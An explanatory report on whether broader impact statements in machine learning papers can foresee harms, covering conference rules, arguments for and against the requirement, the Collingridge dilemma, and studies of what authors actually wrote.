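# Can broader impact statements anticipate the harms of machine learning research?

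## What is a broader impact statement, and when has one anticipated a harm?

A broader impact statement is a passage in a research paper in which the authors discuss how their work might affect society. These statements appear mainly in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data. Researchers in this field publish mostly at large annual conferences. In 2020 one of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), began to require a statement in every paper, and other conferences have since adopted their own rules. Researchers still disagree about whether authors can identify a harm before it occurs, and the debate has intensified since large models began to behave in ways that surprised the people who trained them.

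### How a paper comes to be published

Authors upload their papers to a conference's website before a fixed deadline. The three big machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML (short for the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). All three use double-blind review, which hides the names of authors and reviewers from each other, so authors leave their names off their papers. The reviewers are other researchers, many of whom have their own papers under review at the same conference. ICML aims to give each paper three reviews. NeurIPS reviewers judge a paper by its quality, clarity, significance and originality, and the criteria do not include possible harm to society.

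Authors then read the reviews and answer them in a rebuttal. ICML and NeurIPS (2026) do not accept revised papers at this stage, whereas ICLR lets authors revise during a discussion that anyone with an account can join. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing, weigh the reviews and replies and decide. For its 2026 conference, ICLR took submissions until 24 September 2025, released reviews on 11 November and set 22 January for decisions. If a paper is accepted, its authors upload a "camera-ready" version, with their names on it, for publication.

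Researchers include the impact statement in the first version of the paper they upload, so they often write it before anyone outside their group has used what they made. They can amend it in the camera-ready version, and ICML allows a last round of revisions after the conference. After that, the published statement is fixed and dated, so anyone can compare it with what happened later.

Conferences handle ethical objections separately. A reviewer or area chair can flag a paper for ethical problems, and the conference then sends it to a committee of ethics reviewers for comment. At both ICML and NeurIPS, these reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection process, can do so in extreme cases, regardless of the paper's scientific merit.

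### The history of the requirement

In 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues called on computer scientists to make the downstream consequences of research, good and bad, part of peer review. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) summarises their aims, which included openness about possible impacts and more research on ways to reduce the harmful ones.

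NeurIPS took up the idea two years later. In the 2020 call for papers, the organisers required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The official instructions gave little more guidance, though the conference website linked to two unofficial guides. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, quote the organisers' advice that a discussion was "not applicable" if the work was very theoretical, or "general enough that there is no particular application foreseen".

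The consequences of a poor statement were unclear. The organisers said in their FAQ that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement, but in the call for papers they reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues think this conflict invited confusion about the statement's purpose. NeurIPS introduced its ethics review in the same year, and a reviewer might well have flagged a paper because of its statement.

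The requirement lasted one year in this form. The chairs of the 2021 conference surveyed authors, consulted more widely, and concluded that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed impacts. They replaced the separate section with a checklist of questions about responsible research, which authors answer and attach to the paper. Ashurst and colleagues report that one of the questions was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The question no longer covered benefits, and authors could put the discussion wherever they liked.

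Other venues borrowed from both models. ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service for research on human language, based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, and it also expects authors to discuss possible societal impacts in the paper. By 2024, ICML was asking for a separate impact statement, which NeurIPS had already dropped.

### The rules in 2026

The table lists the current rules of the three machine learning conferences next to those of two security conferences, USENIX Security and the Conference on Computer and Communications Security (ACM CCS).

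| Venue | What it asks of authors | Where the text goes |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A completed checklist; authors should consider negative impacts but need no separate section | Anywhere in the paper or its supplement, with no extra pages allowed |
| ICML | An impact statement | Own section before the references, outside the page limit |
| ICLR | An ethics statement, recommended only | Before the references, at most one page, outside the page limit |
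| USENIX Security | An ethics analysis based on stakeholders, or reasons for using another approach | Appendix of at most one page |
| ACM CCS | An ethics section that follows the USENIX policy | After the main text, outside the page limit |

ICML has the firmest rule of the machine learning conferences, and it is easy to satisfy. Authors whose work has only the well-known consequences of progress in machine learning may copy out a stock text. It acknowledges many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to consider whether they have more to say, but an author can comply without naming a single harm. (Position papers, which argue for a view, need no statement at all.)

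ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application. It does not require them to deal comprehensively with risks "arising from general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". With this exemption, the organisers concede part of the critics' case, though they do not define "unforeseeable".

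NeurIPS doesn't require a statement but gives authors more guidance on what to look for. Its code of ethics lists eight areas of particular concern: safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias and fairness. The conference also tells reviewers that they should generally reward authors for openness about possible harms. ICLR leaves the matter to the authors' judgement. For its 2027 conference, with papers due in September 2026, ICLR made a statement on the use of AI tools compulsory but kept the ethics statement optional.

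Security researchers work under stricter rules, partly because their research can do damage while it is still going on. According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), it may expose sensitive information, disrupt services or put attack methods into the wrong hands. In a stakeholder-based analysis, researchers identify the people and groups their work could affect, and how. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* lists the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy among the venues that have stressed ethical review. Identifying who could be affected is probably easier in security than in machine learning, because a researcher who finds a flaw in a particular lock knows roughly who owns one, while a faster way to train any model could be used by anyone to train anything.

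### Four questions to ask of a named harm

To anticipate a harm is to name it before it occurs. But authors can name a harm closely or vaguely, and a plain yes or no would treat a passing remark like a worked-out prediction. Four questions separate them:

1. Did the authors name the kind of harm?
2. Did they describe the way it would come about, that is, who would do what with the system, and to whom?
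3. Did they give its likelihood, in terms definite enough to mean something?
4. Did they say when to expect it?

This sorting is original to this report, and no conference uses it. Nanayakkara and colleagues looked at some of the same features, such as how specific a statement was and what time frame it gave, but they were describing the statements, not checking them against later events.

Suppose the makers of a program that writes text warn that it "could be used for fake news". Two years later, a company uses the program to fill a website with invented stories and earn advertising money. The makers named the kind of harm, though only broadly, but didn't describe how it would come about. A reader of the warning might have pictured a foreign government before an election, and so watched the wrong people. The phrase "used for" also excludes cases where the program invents a scandal in answer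 to an innocent question, and the person who asked believes it and passes it on. The makers gave no timing and no useful estimate of likelihood, since "could" fits a chance of one in a thousand as well as nine in ten.

The makers might have written instead that there was a 70 per cent chance that, within two years of release, commercial websites would publish invented news from such programs because each article would cost them almost nothing. This version answers all four questions, but it is riskier to write because everyone can see two years later whether the prediction came true. If it did not, the makers would not necessarily have been wrong to say 70 per cent, since a single case can show only whether they gave a likelihood at all.

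Of the four, the kind of harm is by far the easiest to get right. An author could copy the eight areas of concern from the NeurIPS code and loosely name the kind of almost any harm that machine learning systems have done, without telling the reader anything about the paper itself. Naming the kind deserves some credit, since it may lead somebody to look, but it deserves less the longer the list is. The other three answers are more useful to anyone who has to act. The way a harm comes about shows where to step in, its likelihood helps to rank it against other worries, and its timing shows how long there is to prepare.

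### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

A statement may leave out a harm that later occurs because its authors did not look for it, because they found it and did not report it, or because nobody could have known. Everyday language does not clearly separate these cases, a problem that Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, trace to a change in terms. Robert Merton wrote in 1936 of "unanticipated" consequences, meaning outcomes that the people acting had not foreseen. Most researchers now speak of "unintended" consequences, a wider term that also covers outcomes people foresaw but did not intend. Do and colleagues cite Parvin and Pollock's warning that the loose usage lets people "abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions".

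A laboratory might release software for swapping faces in video, intending it for film studios, and people might then use it to make fake pornography. If the researchers wrote beforehand that this would happen and released the software anyway, the harm is unintended but foreseen. If neither they nor anyone else concerned mentioned the possibility, the harm is unforeseen, or unanticipated. It was still foreseeable, because a competent person could have named it with the knowledge of the time. A harm is unforeseeable only if no competent person could have done so.

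It is easier to show that a harm was foreseeable than that it was unforeseeable. One clear warning from before the harm occurred is enough to prove that it was foreseeable. A lack of warnings is much weaker evidence that it was unforeseeable, because people may never have considered the question. Hindsight is a poor guide too, since almost any harm looks obvious afterward. So a harm missing from an impact statement does not by itself support the critics. The omission counts against the whole idea of asking authors only if the harm was unforeseeable; otherwise, it is a reason to write better statements.

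The critics' best candidates for unforeseeable harm come from large models, which can be general-purpose and can have emergent abilities. A general-purpose model is one that people can put to many uses its makers did not choose. The main example is the large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Its makers may find it hard to describe how a harm will come about, because strangers decide what the model is for. An emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that the smaller models' scores did not predict. If a harm depends on an ability the authors do not know the model has, they may not foresee even what kind of harm it will be.

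A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of earlier training runs, that predicts a model's average error from its size, the amount of data and the computing power. It seems to offer some help in anticipating harms, but average error doesn't measure specific abilities. Researchers may be able to forecast fairly precisely how well their next model will predict the next word of a text, and still not know whether it will be able to write a working computer virus.

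## Should authors be required to name harms they cannot be sure of?

Nobody who writes an impact statement can be certain of the harms in it. Supporters of the requirement accept this and still want authors to write one. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case for the requirement. The twelve computer scientists behind the proposal first published it as a blog post in 2018.

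### The case for asking

Hecht and colleagues object that computer scientists fill their papers and grant applications with the good their work will do and seldom mention harms. They compare this to a medical community that wrote only about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. They want peer reviewers to insist that authors consider "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative", and support each one with earlier research or reputable journalism. An applicant seeking money to build robots that care for older people at home would have to discuss what happens to care workers, of whom the United States had more than a million. If the applicant promised only lower costs and less drudgery, reviewers would reject the application for misdescribing the project's effects.

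They also say what should happen when the harms seem to outweigh the benefits. Authors should first look for another technology or policy that would change that. If they find none, reviewers of grant applications should be very critical, since taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. A finished paper whose harms seem to outweigh its benefits should still be published, but colleagues should count a long record of such papers against a researcher in hiring and promotion, much as they would plagiarism. The NeurIPS rule of 2020 carried no such penalty.

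Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, extend the case and sort the possible benefits into four groups:

- **Anticipation.** Researchers know what their method can do and where it breaks down, so they may see uses and risks that others miss, and see them sooner. Laws tend to lag well behind a disruptive technology, and an early warning gives lawmakers more time.
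- **Action.** Once someone has named a harm, other researchers can work on safeguards, governments can legislate before the damage occurs, and the public can put pressure on companies.
- **Reflection.** Authors who have had to consider the effects of their work may choose their next project differently.
- **Coordination.** Anyone who reads many statements can see where researchers agree about a risk and where they don't.

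Not all of these benefits require authors to predict correctly. Action depends heavily on accurate warnings, because a government that legislates against a harm that never comes has wasted its time. Reflection depends on them less, because a researcher who worries about the wrong thing might still choose a better project. Evidence that authors predict badly would therefore weaken only part of the case. Prunkl and colleagues do not assume that any of the benefits will follow. They call the success of the requirement "by no means guaranteed" and devote much of their paper to what might go wrong.

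### Objections to the requirement

One worry is that authors lack the expertise. Few computer scientists are trained in how technologies affect societies, and even the social scientists who specialise in the question find it hard. Prunkl and colleagues compare the requirement to making ethicists state whether a computer could feasibly implement their idea of fairness, which they say would seem odd. They also cite an experiment by Owen and Goldberg, in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list their projects' risks, including risks to society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety. Very few addressed the environment, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger effects had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects.

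Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a set of recommendations from a non-profit whose partners include technology companies and universities, proposes dividing the work. Researchers know their own work best and can describe its limits and likely applications, but tracing the effects of those applications takes people from many fields. The nanoscience experiment supports this proposal fairly well, and so do the interviews that Do and colleagues held with 20 computer scientists at North American universities. The interviewees generally thought that considering unintended consequences was important but rarely did so. The main obstacles they described were the lack of any formal method and the pressure to publish quickly. Guidance and time could reduce both, though people explaining their own omissions may be inclined to blame the system rather than themselves.

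A second worry is that basic research may be too general for anyone to say where it will lead. Partnership on AI gives the example of a new form of gradient descent, the procedure by which most models learn from their errors. Such a method is so far from any particular use that its possible consequences are "combinatorially many". The proposed answer is that authors should write more when their contribution is larger and closer to an application, and should concentrate on what their own paper adds. For a small improvement to a familiar technique, they could cite an earlier discussion of its risks. This seems sensible, but Partnership on AI admits two weaknesses. Authors could play down their contribution to avoid the work, and a small improvement sometimes makes a harmful technology cheap or accurate enough for widespread use.

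Hecht and colleagues are less willing to excuse general research. They want even people who work on data storage and graphics processors to discuss privacy, because cheap storage and fast processing gave companies a reason to collect all the user data they could and keep it indefinitely. No single paper on storage caused this, but an author could have named the harm without knowing which company would cause it. The example suggests that the harms of general research are sometimes easier to foresee for a whole field than for a single paper.

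Critics also say that a requirement invites speculation. Prunkl and colleagues note that a poor statement can be uninformative, biased, misleading or overly speculative. Hecht and colleagues reply that the field already tolerates speculation about benefits. An author who predicts that a method will help doctors is speculating as much as one who predicts that it will help burglars. This is a strong argument for treating both kinds of claim alike, but it doesn't show that authors should speculate more, because a conference could also be consistent by banning both.

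To limit speculation, Hecht and colleagues suggest a first threshold for a "reasonable" impact: authors should address any negative impact relevant to their paper that has received significant media coverage. This threshold is fair to authors, who can hardly claim they had no way of knowing about such an impact. It also limits what the requirement can achieve, because somebody has already noticed any harm that the media have covered. Authors who did only this would be connecting known harms to new work, which can be useful but would seldom give the early warning that Prunkl and colleagues hope for.

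Hecht and colleagues also think that many uses of an invention are predictable with reasonable certainty. For example, they say people could see many years ago that self-driving cars "could severely disrupt the job market". Judged by the four questions, this prediction names the kind of harm and roughly how it would come about. It gives no date, and "could" doesn't indicate how likely the harm is, as in the warning about fake news. They may well be right that the risk was obvious, but people can recognize a risk without knowing how to rank it against others or predict when it will occur.

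A list of harms might also give authors and readers a false sense of security if it omits the worst one. Partnership on AI thinks this could be more dangerous than having no list, particularly if researchers treat the exercise as a one-time hurdle. It recommends revising the assessment as the research develops, but a conference paper is poorly suited to that because its text is fixed soon after acceptance. But a paper that mentions no harms may reassure its readers too. Hecht and colleagues prefer even a boilerplate statement to none, while Prunkl and colleagues fear that shallow assessments will crowd out careful ones, though neither group tested its view on readers.

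The last common objection is that, by asking for a statement, a conference may suggest that authors can fully foresee the consequences of their research in a few paragraphs, and so make ethics look easy. Partnership on AI wants authors to get better at anticipating harms through practice, and does not expect them to find every one. This clarification helps only if authors and readers hear it. Prunkl and colleagues complain that the organisers of NeurIPS 2020 gave little explanation of what the statements were for, which left researchers free to assume that they were meant to foresee every consequence.

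Authors may also have reasons to leave out harms they can see. If reviewers decide whether to publish a paper based on the risks its authors list, authors will be tempted to hide the worst ones. Companies may prefer to discuss risks that have little to do with how they make money. Partnership on AI therefore proposes that ordinary reviewers judge only how carefully authors considered the consequences, and that a separate panel from several disciplines judge the danger. A detailed account of misuse could also serve as instructions. Authors could then show reviewers the full discussion and cut the dangerous parts before publication, but anyone who later compared the published statement with events would underestimate what its authors had foreseen.

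### The Collingridge dilemma

Authors submit a paper after they have finished the research. Prunkl and colleagues contrast this with an institutional review board, the committee that approves research on human subjects before it begins. But submission comes very early in the development of any technology that grows out of the paper. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is difficult to act at that stage.

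Collingridge argued that people can still control a technology early in its life, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote this passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* and note that writers on innovation cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument.

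The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why a technology's harms tend to be hard to foresee early and hard to control later. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after products built from it have sold widely and people have rearranged their lives around them. By then, it has supporters who want to keep it. For example, a laboratory could easily drop a face recognition program that runs only on its own computer, but it has little evidence that it should. After police forces, airports and phone makers have bought the program, there is plenty of evidence, but each buyer has a reason to resist giving it up.

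An impact statement is meant to improve what people know in the early period, and Collingridge gives some reason to doubt that it will achieve much. His own remedies mostly concern the later period. Genus and Stirling list several: keeping more than one technical option open, choosing technologies that still perform acceptably after mistakes, making experts less dogmatic, and avoiding dependence on a few very large installations when many small ones would do. Another is favouring corrigibility, the ease with which people can correct a decision after it turns out badly. An author who took this seriously would discuss how hard a release would be to reverse, as well as what might go wrong. For example, a laboratory that puts a model's files on the internet loses the ability to switch the model off, which it would have kept by running the model only on its own servers.

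Genus and Stirling also see some hope of avoiding the largest mistakes early, because people may need to know only how similar decisions turned out, even if they know little about a new technology. Authors who cannot predict the effects of a new way to generate video can still find out what happened with earlier ways to fake photographs. This helps less when a technology does not closely resemble earlier ones.

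### Exploring instead of predicting

A school of thought called responsible innovation starts from the dilemma. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out its best-known framework in 2013, with four parts: anticipation, reflexivity (questioning one's own assumptions), inclusion of the people affected, and responsiveness (changing course when new information or public values call for it). In this tradition, anticipation means exploring what might plausibly happen, an aim Genus and Stirling sum up as "exploring possibilities (not making predictions)".

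An author predicting the effects of a voice-cloning program would try to say which harm will occur. An author exploring them would describe several futures, such as one in which criminals imitate relatives on the telephone and another in which courts stop trusting recordings, and then ask which decisions would be sensible in all of them. Marking some generated recordings so that software can detect them might help in both. Authors can do this without knowing which future is coming, so the objection that they cannot predict it is much weaker.

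One drawback of statements that only explore possible harms is that they can hardly turn out to be wrong. They may describe a kind of harm and how it would come about without giving its likelihood or timing. A government that can afford only one safeguard needs to know which harm to prepare for first. Genus and Stirling raise a political difficulty, arguing that writers on responsible innovation say too little about power, and that discussing how to introduce a technology responsibly can displace the question of whether to choose a different one. Listing possible harms also does not give anyone the authority to act on them.

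Exploration also depends on the imagination of whoever does it. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) borrow a distinction from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who attributed bad forecasts to failures of nerve, when people refuse to believe in a new possibility, and failures of imagination, when their picture of the future is too limited. Researchers in artificial intelligence rarely lack nerve, since they tend to think their methods could solve almost any problem. Boyarskaya and colleagues conjecture that failures of imagination often explain why these researchers miss harms.

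In some of these failures, authors think of a system's users and forget the people it ranks or describes, such as the musicians on a streaming service or the academics on a website where students rate their teachers. In others, they overlook how a system might later be used. Developers first built general sentiment-detection programs to assess product reviews, and people later used them to predict suicidal intent, where a mistake does much more harm. Checklists may not help, because they are usually too general to fit the system at hand and can teach authors to look only for the harms listed. Boyarskaya and colleagues recommend asking the people affected, as well as specialists such as social workers, both when researchers design a system and when they deal with its effects.

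Their evidence is modest. They read 35 preprints of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020, which can show that authors left people out but not how many more harms those authors would have caught with more imagination. But if their conjecture is right, many of the harms that authors miss are foreseeable in the strict sense, because a competent person who asked the right people could have named them.

### The objection from surprise

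All of these replies assume that the harms worth naming are within somebody's reach. The most serious objection denies this, and it runs as follows:

1. A statement can list only those harms that its authors can foresee.
2. The gravest harms come from behaviour that nobody foresaw.
3. So statements miss the gravest harms.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) provides the best support for this line of thought, although it is about regulators, not authors. It treats AI as a complex system, whose many parts interact in ways that are hard to infer from the parts themselves. Such systems can develop new properties suddenly, and a small fault can spread from one network to another, as when a power failure cuts off the internet and the loss of the internet causes further power failures. They are also prone to tail risks, which are very unlikely but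 very damaging. Researchers writing about a new model can't inspect the networks that other people will later connect it to. The paper criticises the European Union's AI Act on similar grounds, because the Act defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects and so largely ignores harms that spread unpredictably. Hecht's request for "reasonable" impacts and ICML's exemption for "unforeseeable" applications are open to the same criticism.

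The argument moves from what authors *can* foresee to what nobody *did* foresee, but a harm that nobody foresaw may still have been foreseeable. To avoid this problem, the critic has to claim that the gravest harms come from behaviour that nobody *could* have foreseen. That is a much stronger claim, and a lack of warnings would not be enough to support it.

The claim about what authors can list is true almost by definition if they work alone. Evidence could show how far their foresight extends, and how much further it goes with help. Researchers could show an unpublished paper to social scientists and to people the system would affect, and compare the harms each group named with those its authors named. If the other groups named harms that the authors had missed but later agreed were plausible, the limit would lie in effort or imagination, which a better procedure could improve. If all the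 groups missed the same harms, and those harms then occurred, the critic would have a stronger case.

The claim about the gravest harms is wholly empirical. Testing it would mean ranking actual harms by severity, finding out what caused each one, and searching for dated warnings from before it happened. The ranking should come before the search, or the investigator may count as grave only the harms that fit the theory. A harm with such a warning no longer supports the critic's claim. The causes matter too, because a fraudster who uses a model as its makers expected does harm without the model behaving in a surprising way.

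An investigator would also have to distinguish an unexpected ability from an unexpected harm. Suppose the makers of a new model are astonished to find that it is good at breaking into computers. People have known for decades what criminals do once they break into computers, so the makers could have named the kind of harm and perhaps how it would come about, while getting its timing badly wrong. Whether this supports the critic depends on which of the four questions a statement has to answer.

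Even a complete record of past harms might not settle the question. Tail risks are rare, so the gravest harms may not have happened yet, and a few years without them are weak evidence about the risk. For these harms, the critic has to rely on analogies with financial markets and power networks, and supporters of the requirement can't point to successful warnings either. Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should be able to act early despite the uncertainty and change course as they learn. They compare AI to an epidemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone has full information. If they are right, early warnings are valuable even when they are unreliable, but it remains to be shown that authors can supply them.

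## What did authors write when they were asked?

NeurIPS published 1,898 papers in 2020, the only year it required a separate statement in every paper. Ashurst and colleagues collected all the statements and found that they averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and that half had no more than 138 words. Some authors wrote only "Not applicable". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

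### How much authors wrote

About 10 per cent of the papers had a statement that made no genuine attempt to discuss broader impacts. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement over 60 words as a genuine attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They classed 185 of these as opt-outs, but 74 of the 361 were ambiguous, so the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 11 per cent. Opt-outs were most common among theory papers (25 per cent) and rare among applied papers (2 per cent). The organisers had excused very theoretical work, but three-quarters of the theory papers still included a genuine statement.

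Length is only a rough guide to effort. Statements averaged 182 words in papers from American institutions and 135 in papers from Chinese institutions, but some of that gap may come from the difficulty of writing in a second language. Differences between subjects are harder to explain this way. Even without the GPT-3 paper, statements on language processing averaged 223 words, compared with 166 for computer vision, which includes face recognition.

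When NeurIPS made the discussion of broader impacts voluntary in 2021, most authors left it out. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) searched that year's papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9 per cent. Because such a search misses discussions that use other words, the researchers also read a dozen of the 1,566 papers without a match, and found no discussion of impacts in any of them. A sample that small can't rule out a discussion in one in five of those papers, but even that would bring the total to fewer than half of all the papers.

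In *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) studied two music conferences with different rules. ISMIR, which covers the analysis of music by computer, gave authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024, and 37 of 133 papers used it. Six of those said only that an ethics board had approved the project. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires a statement, and 49 of its 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025 had one. But its guidelines are mainly about funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and few authors wrote about anything else. Barnett and colleagues also read 25 prominent papers on generating music, many from large technology companies, and found some kind of ethics statement in 13.

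The most recent count comes from computer security. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers whose authors built programs that use a language model to break into computer systems. Most of the papers predate the strict rules that security conferences adopted for 2026.

| Papers | Rule | Share with a statement | Median length | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required, with an opt-out | 90% after opt-outs | 138 words | Ashurst and colleagues |
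| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged | 33% | 113 words in the main text | Liu and colleagues |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 28% | 148 words | Barnett and colleagues |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI papers | Required | 98% | Not given; often one paragraph | Barnett and colleagues |
| Prominent music papers | Varied | 52% | 147 words | Barnett and colleagues |
| Programs that attack computers | Varied | 68%, of which just over half in a section of their own | Not given | Happe and Cito |

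The NeurIPS and ISMIR figures cover only accepted papers, so they may give too favourable a picture of authors as a whole. The organisers of NeurIPS 2020 reported that about 9 per cent of submissions lacked the compulsory section, which authors had to add if the conference accepted their paper.

### Harms and benefits

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the 2020 statements, chosen at random, and sorted them by theme. Efficiency was the most common theme, appearing in 30 per cent of statements, and authors mostly presented it as a virtue of their method. Bias followed at 24 per cent, robustness and reliability at 21.3 per cent, and privacy at 19.3 per cent. Ten per cent of statements mentioned the environment, 6.3 per cent mentioned labour, and 6 per cent mentioned the media, where the main worry was fake news and faked images.

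These percentages count authors who mentioned a subject for any reason, including as a benefit. An author who wrote that a method would keep personal data on people's own devices counted towards privacy, as did one who warned of surveillance. Some authors counted under "environment" promised to save energy, and some who mentioned bias meant a statistical error unrelated to discrimination. The share of authors who named each subject as a harm is therefore lower, and Nanayakkara and colleagues don't report it. The percentages also depend a good deal on one reader's judgement, because the paper's first author did the coding, though she discussed the themes with her co-authors.

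Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" in all the statements and found an average of 4.6 positive words and 3.6 negative ones. Synonyms of "limitation" appeared in only 37 per cent of statements. They call the method crude, since an author can describe a benefit, such as a use in hospitals, without using any of these words. The same is true of harms such as surveillance. But a closer reading by Nanayakkara and colleagues suggests the same tendency. Some authors mentioned no harms, some denied that there were any, and others put a brief caveat at the end. One group listed the benefits of its work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and then added that any such method might be put to military use.

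In its 2021 checklist, NeurIPS asked authors only about negative impacts, but Liu and colleagues found that 84 of the 231 statements they coded discussed benefits, and some discussed nothing else. In 33 statements, authors attributed the possible harm to a "malicious" or "nefarious" user, usually someone making deepfakes or spying on people. In 41, they warned against using the method in settings it was not meant for.

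Liu and colleagues worry that authors who concentrate on malicious users will miss the harm that well-meaning people do. The two kinds of harm need different remedies. Keeping the code private may stop a blackmailer, but a doctor who trusts a program too much needs to know more about its limits.

Among the music papers, 29 ISMIR statements discussed ethical implications substantively, and Barnett and colleagues found 17 different harms in them. Copyright infringement was the most common, with 13 mentions, followed by job losses for musicians and sound engineers, with eight. Only three statements mentioned the climate, though Barnett and colleagues think it was relevant to most of the papers.

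### How many of the four questions they answered

Authors who mentioned a harm nearly always said what kind it was, often in a word or two, and some also described how it would happen. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote two warnings about jobs. In one, the authors wrote that unemployment "may increase" because of the automation that deep learning makes possible, which could be said of almost any paper in the field. In the other, the authors had designed an algorithm that could plan thousands of processes at once in community health work, far more than a person could. They warned that this might encourage health services to replace workers' contact with patients with automated calls and texts. A health service could act on this warning, because it describes the decision that would lead to job losses.

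Nobody counted how many of the NeurIPS statements reached this level of detail. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 64.3 per cent of them mentioned someone whom the work might affect, but many of these authors named only a field such as healthcare, and often as a beneficiary. Happe and Cito came closer to a count in their audit of 54 papers on programs that break into computers. In 31 of the papers, the authors acknowledged that someone could misuse the program, and in 19 they gave a concrete example or effect. These authors should find it unusually easy to describe how a harm comes about, because misusing such a program looks much like using it. The share of papers with this much detail is therefore probably lower in most other subjects.

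Authors seldom proposed remedies either. Of the 231 statements from 2021, 26 suggested a way to reduce the harm and five reported having acted to reduce it. More often, authors left the task to people applying the method, to their whole subfield or to future research. In the security papers, 91 per cent of authors described how they had protected their own experiment, but only 15 per cent reported a concrete measure to protect anyone else. This may be another sign that authors had not thought through how the harm would happen, since a detailed account often suggests where it could be stopped. They may also have known of a remedy but considered it someone else's responsibility.

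Authors almost never estimated how likely a harm was. None of the studies counted such estimates, but the statements they quote rely on "could", "may" and "potential". When authors in Nanayakkara and colleagues' sample discussed uncertainty, they usually meant uncertainty about the method, for example that a guarantee would fail if its assumptions did not hold. This can be useful to an engineer, but it doesn't show how likely any harm to society is.

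Authors did little better on timing. In the same sample, 31 statements (10.3 per cent) touched on when effects might appear, and they rarely went beyond contrasting immediate and long-term effects. Ashurst and colleagues mention a statement whose authors considered impacts within the next six months, which at least sets a limit that readers can check. In nine of the security papers, authors mentioned that future language models would change how well their program worked, mostly as good news. Only two added that better models would also make the program more dangerous. In the other 52, authors did not mention that the danger from a program they had already released could grow without further work on their part.

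### Low effort or lack of foresight?

A vague statement may reflect a lack of effort or the limits of what its author could foresee. Most of the direct evidence on effort comes from *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020), which reports an online survey conducted while the requirement was new. The survey received 50 replies, about three-quarters of them from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of these authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 83.8 per cent had written it without help from outside their team. Almost half said it had not been difficult. More than 75 per cent believed that the statements had no effect on the decision on their paper, which may explain why they spent so little time on them.

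Some respondents may have spent little time on their statements because they doubted they could foresee the effects of their work. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," and others did not feel qualified to judge those effects. The survey doesn't show whether the low effort came from doubt or from indifference. It is also small, and Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through mailing lists and social media, which probably attracted people with strong opinions.

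Do and colleagues learned more about the reasons by interviewing 20 computer scientists, all of whom worked on applied research. Eighteen could recall a project of their own with unintended consequences. Ten said they did not spend enough time thinking about such consequences, and four said they spent none. Several reasons were unrelated to the difficulty of prediction. Some interviewees relied on their university's review board to catch problems, although American rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large. Others felt that research meant to do good needed less scrutiny, or that nobody would bother to misuse an academic prototype.

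Some interviewees described a lack of foresight. One language researcher found it "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before seeing a system in use. This researcher's group had put a demonstration online, expecting few visitors, and received more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. Another interviewee changed research topic after strangers on Reddit, commenting on a video of the project, raised a problem the researcher had not considered. Strangers could see this problem from a video, so it was possible to foresee. None of the 20 interviewees had used existing aids for anticipating problems, such as sets of cards with questions about a technology's effects, so their pessimism about foresight was largely untested.

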